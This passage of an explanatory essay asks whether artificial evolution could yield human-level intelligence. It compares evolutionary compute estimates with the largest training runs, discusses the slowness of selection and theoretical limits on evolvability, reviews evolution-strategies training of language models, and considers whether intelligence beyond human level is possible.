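The third step of the argument is about computing power. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which forecast AI progress from biological quantities. Her "evolution anchor" is the computation done by all nervous systems in our evolutionary past, which she estimated at about 10^41 operations (single additions or multiplications). She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system performing about 10^4 operations per second, as in a tiny worm, for roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. She treated the total as a generous upper limit and gave it little weight in her forecast.

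Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Depending on the level of detail, simulating one neuron for a second takes between about one operation and 10^10. Over a billion years, that comes to between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. (They express the result as the speed needed to finish within a year. Their published range starts at 10^31 operations per second, but the inputs they list give 10^34.)

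The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that lack of computing power is a likely reason why nobody evolves complex software. He also quotes Matt Mahoney's estimate of how many operations living cells have performed during evolution. Mahoney assumes 10^31 cells with a million DNA letters each, copied about once every million seconds for three billion years. That gives 10^48 copying operations, or closer to 10^50 operations if reading genes and building proteins are included.

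As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4. Later models may well have used more.

| What the estimate counts | Operations | Number of such training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Neurons, simplest models (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
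| Copying of all DNA (Mahoney) | 10^48 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Neurons, most detailed models (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |

Even the lowest figure, 10^41 operations, is far out of reach. AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so they would need 10^29 joules, more than a hundred million times the energy humanity uses in a year.

The estimates of the computation required depend heavily on a few assumptions. The level of detail in a simulated neuron shifts the total by ten orders of magnitude, and the starting point matters almost as much. Before agriculture, fewer than ten million people lived at any one time, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons for six million years, at 1,000 operations per second each, would take 2 × 10^35 operations, compared with 3 × 10^44 for all animals over a billion years. But the shorter run would have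 to begin with something as capable as an ape.

None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate an environment, with its gravity, weather and predators. Simulating all of that down to the atoms would take an absurdly large amount of computation, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature so closely. The estimates also assume that one Earth is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, the expected amount of computation is a million times larger.

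On the other hand, natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and much of the selection went into arms races between parasites and immune systems. Big brains also use energy and take time to mature, so selection often worked against them. A programmer could instead select for intelligence directly, using a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would lower Cotra's figure to 10^36, equivalent to two billion of the largest training runs. A reduction of 15 would lower it to 10^26, less than one such run.

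So we can't tell from the anchor whether evolving intelligence would take too much computation. Most of the possible reduction in computation comes from steering the process towards intelligence. That is in tension with the hope that open-ended evolution will do the job, because every such choice is one more thing that a person designs. A world without a score would be closer to nature, but it could produce little more than the digital equivalent of bacteria for nearly all of its run, as nature did.

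### Why selection learns slowly

Selection extracts very little information from each generation. If half the offspring survive, choosing the survivors supplies about one bit. At that rate, a billion generations would supply at most 125 megabytes. The physicist David MacKay found that a population without sex can gain roughly one bit per generation in a simple model where each gene adds to fitness separately. With sex, which combines good genes from different parents, the gain can be as large as the square root of the number of genetic sites, or about 10,000 bits for a hundred million sites.

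Useful mutations also take a long time to spread. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses two standard formulas from population genetics. If carriers of a mutation have 1 + s times as many children as others in a population of N, then

chance of spreading ≈ 2s,
generations to reach everyone ≈ 2 ln(N) / s.

In a population of a million, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage, which is large, has a 6% chance of spreading. If copying errs once in a hundred million letters, that exact mutation occurs about once every hundred generations, so it takes around 1,700 generations for one that spreads to appear. It then takes about 920 more to reach everyone. At 20 years per generation, the whole process takes more than 50,000 years.

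Designs with several interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. When only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So B usually spreads only after A is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

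A computer can run generations much faster than nature and make the best candidate the parent of the entire next generation, but neither change provides information about which direction of mutation is better.

### Problems that evolution can't climb

Selection can't solve some problems, however fast it runs. Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning, in which candidates change through random mutation and selection responds only to their average performance. A task is evolvable if a population can get close to the best performance without the population size or the number of generations exploding as the task grows.

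Valiant showed that one simple family of tasks is not evolvable. In one such task, a lamp lights whenever an odd number of the switches in a hidden group are on, and the group could be any subset of 50 switches. A candidate that names the wrong group predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch. Since all wrong answers score the same, selection can't favor those that are nearly right and may have to search about 10^15 groups. Someone who writes each observation as an equation can find the group after little more than 50 observations. Competent learners can therefore solve problems that evolution can't, though evolution could in principle produce such a learner, as it produced us.

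In OneMax, the route to the top of the fitness landscape is short. Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) proves that on some other landscapes of finite size, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in a feasible time, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. The number of steps grows too fast with the number of genes. This limits evolution, but it also lets a population keep improving practically forever. Kaznatcheev connects this to the slow, continuing gains of Lenski's bacteria.

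Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly obtain human-like AI by learning from data. Their imaginary engineer can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as needed and use any learning method. The engineer must find a program of limited size whose behaviour in each situation is appropriate slightly more often than chance. They show that a fast method for this would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If the proof holds, it also covers evolutionary methods that learn from such data.

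Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He points out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method quickly learns every possible pattern of situations and responses, but human behaviour is only one of these patterns and may be much easier to learn than the hardest. To repair the proof, someone would have to define precisely what makes behaviour human-like and show that real learning systems, which learn some patterns more easily than others, cannot learn such behaviour quickly.

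Guerzhoy's reply resembles Häggström's objection to the use of the no-free-lunch theorem, and it seems right. Hard cases within a family don't make every member hard. The theorem also fits evolution imperfectly, because natural selection only required creatures to cope well enough, not to match a given record of behaviour. Valiant's and Kaznatcheev's results have the same limitation, since nobody knows whether the landscape that leads to intelligence resembles the hidden switches, OneMax or something in between.

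### Evolving the weights of a language model

If blind search from scratch costs too much, researchers can start closer to the goal. They can let language models write the mutations, or they can mutate a language model itself. The second approach uses evolution strategies, the method by which POET trained its walkers:

1. The program makes several copies of the model and adds small random changes, ε1 to εn, to all the weights of each copy.
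2. It tests every copy and gives it a score R, measured relative to the average.
3. It moves the original weights θ by (α/n) × (R1ε1 + … + Rnεn), where α sets the size of the step.

The weights move towards changes that raised the score and away from changes that lowered it. The method doesn't require calculating a gradient, so it needs less memory and works with any score, even one that jumps abruptly.

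In theory, this should fail badly for a large model. A random direction among d weights captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. With 30 copies of a model with seven billion weights, the share is about four billionths.

Xin Qiu and colleagues found otherwise in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), using only 30 copies per step to train models with up to about eight billion weights. On a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, a model with three billion weights solved about 60% of cases after this training, compared with roughly a third after the better of two common forms of reinforcement learning. This is probably because a trained language model already has most of the skills it needs, so many different small changes to its weights can bring them out.

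The comparison covers a narrow task, and later results are less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolutionary strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning with a similar amount of computing. But the models lost more of their earlier abilities, apparently because random changes disturb weights unrelated to the task.

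Evolution is easier to scale up when the random changes take less computation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, builds the changes to each table of weights from two much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. The paper reports that the method is roughly a hundred times faster than the ordinary one for models with a billion weights and large populations.

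These experiments show that random variation can improve networks with billions of weights, which removes one practical objection to evolving intelligence. They provide little evidence about how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence from nothing, because the networks had gained most of their abilities from gradient training on human text before evolution began.

### Human level, beyond it and without limit

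Human-level intelligence is possible, because people have it. The estimates above leave open whether artificial evolution could reach it with feasible resources.

There is also good reason to think that greater than human intelligence is possible. Natural selection stopped enlarging the human brain when the benefits no longer outweighed the extra food, longer childhood and greater risk at birth, and computers don't face these constraints in the same form. Programs already surpass every human at chess and Go. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to build a civilisation had already reached a natural maximum of intelligence.

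Unlimited intelligence is a separate question, because many tasks limit how well anyone can do them. No one can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, or call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. At other tasks a system could improve forever, but more ability would soon bring little benefit. If errors in a weather forecast double every day, halving the error in today's measurements adds one day of useful forecast, and adding ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

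Unlimited growth in intelligence therefore needs an unlimited supply of tasks in which greater ability still makes a difference. Mathematics may provide one, since there is no hardest theorem. A machine with finite memory couldn't prove every theorem, but it could surpass human mathematicians long before it ran out of memory.
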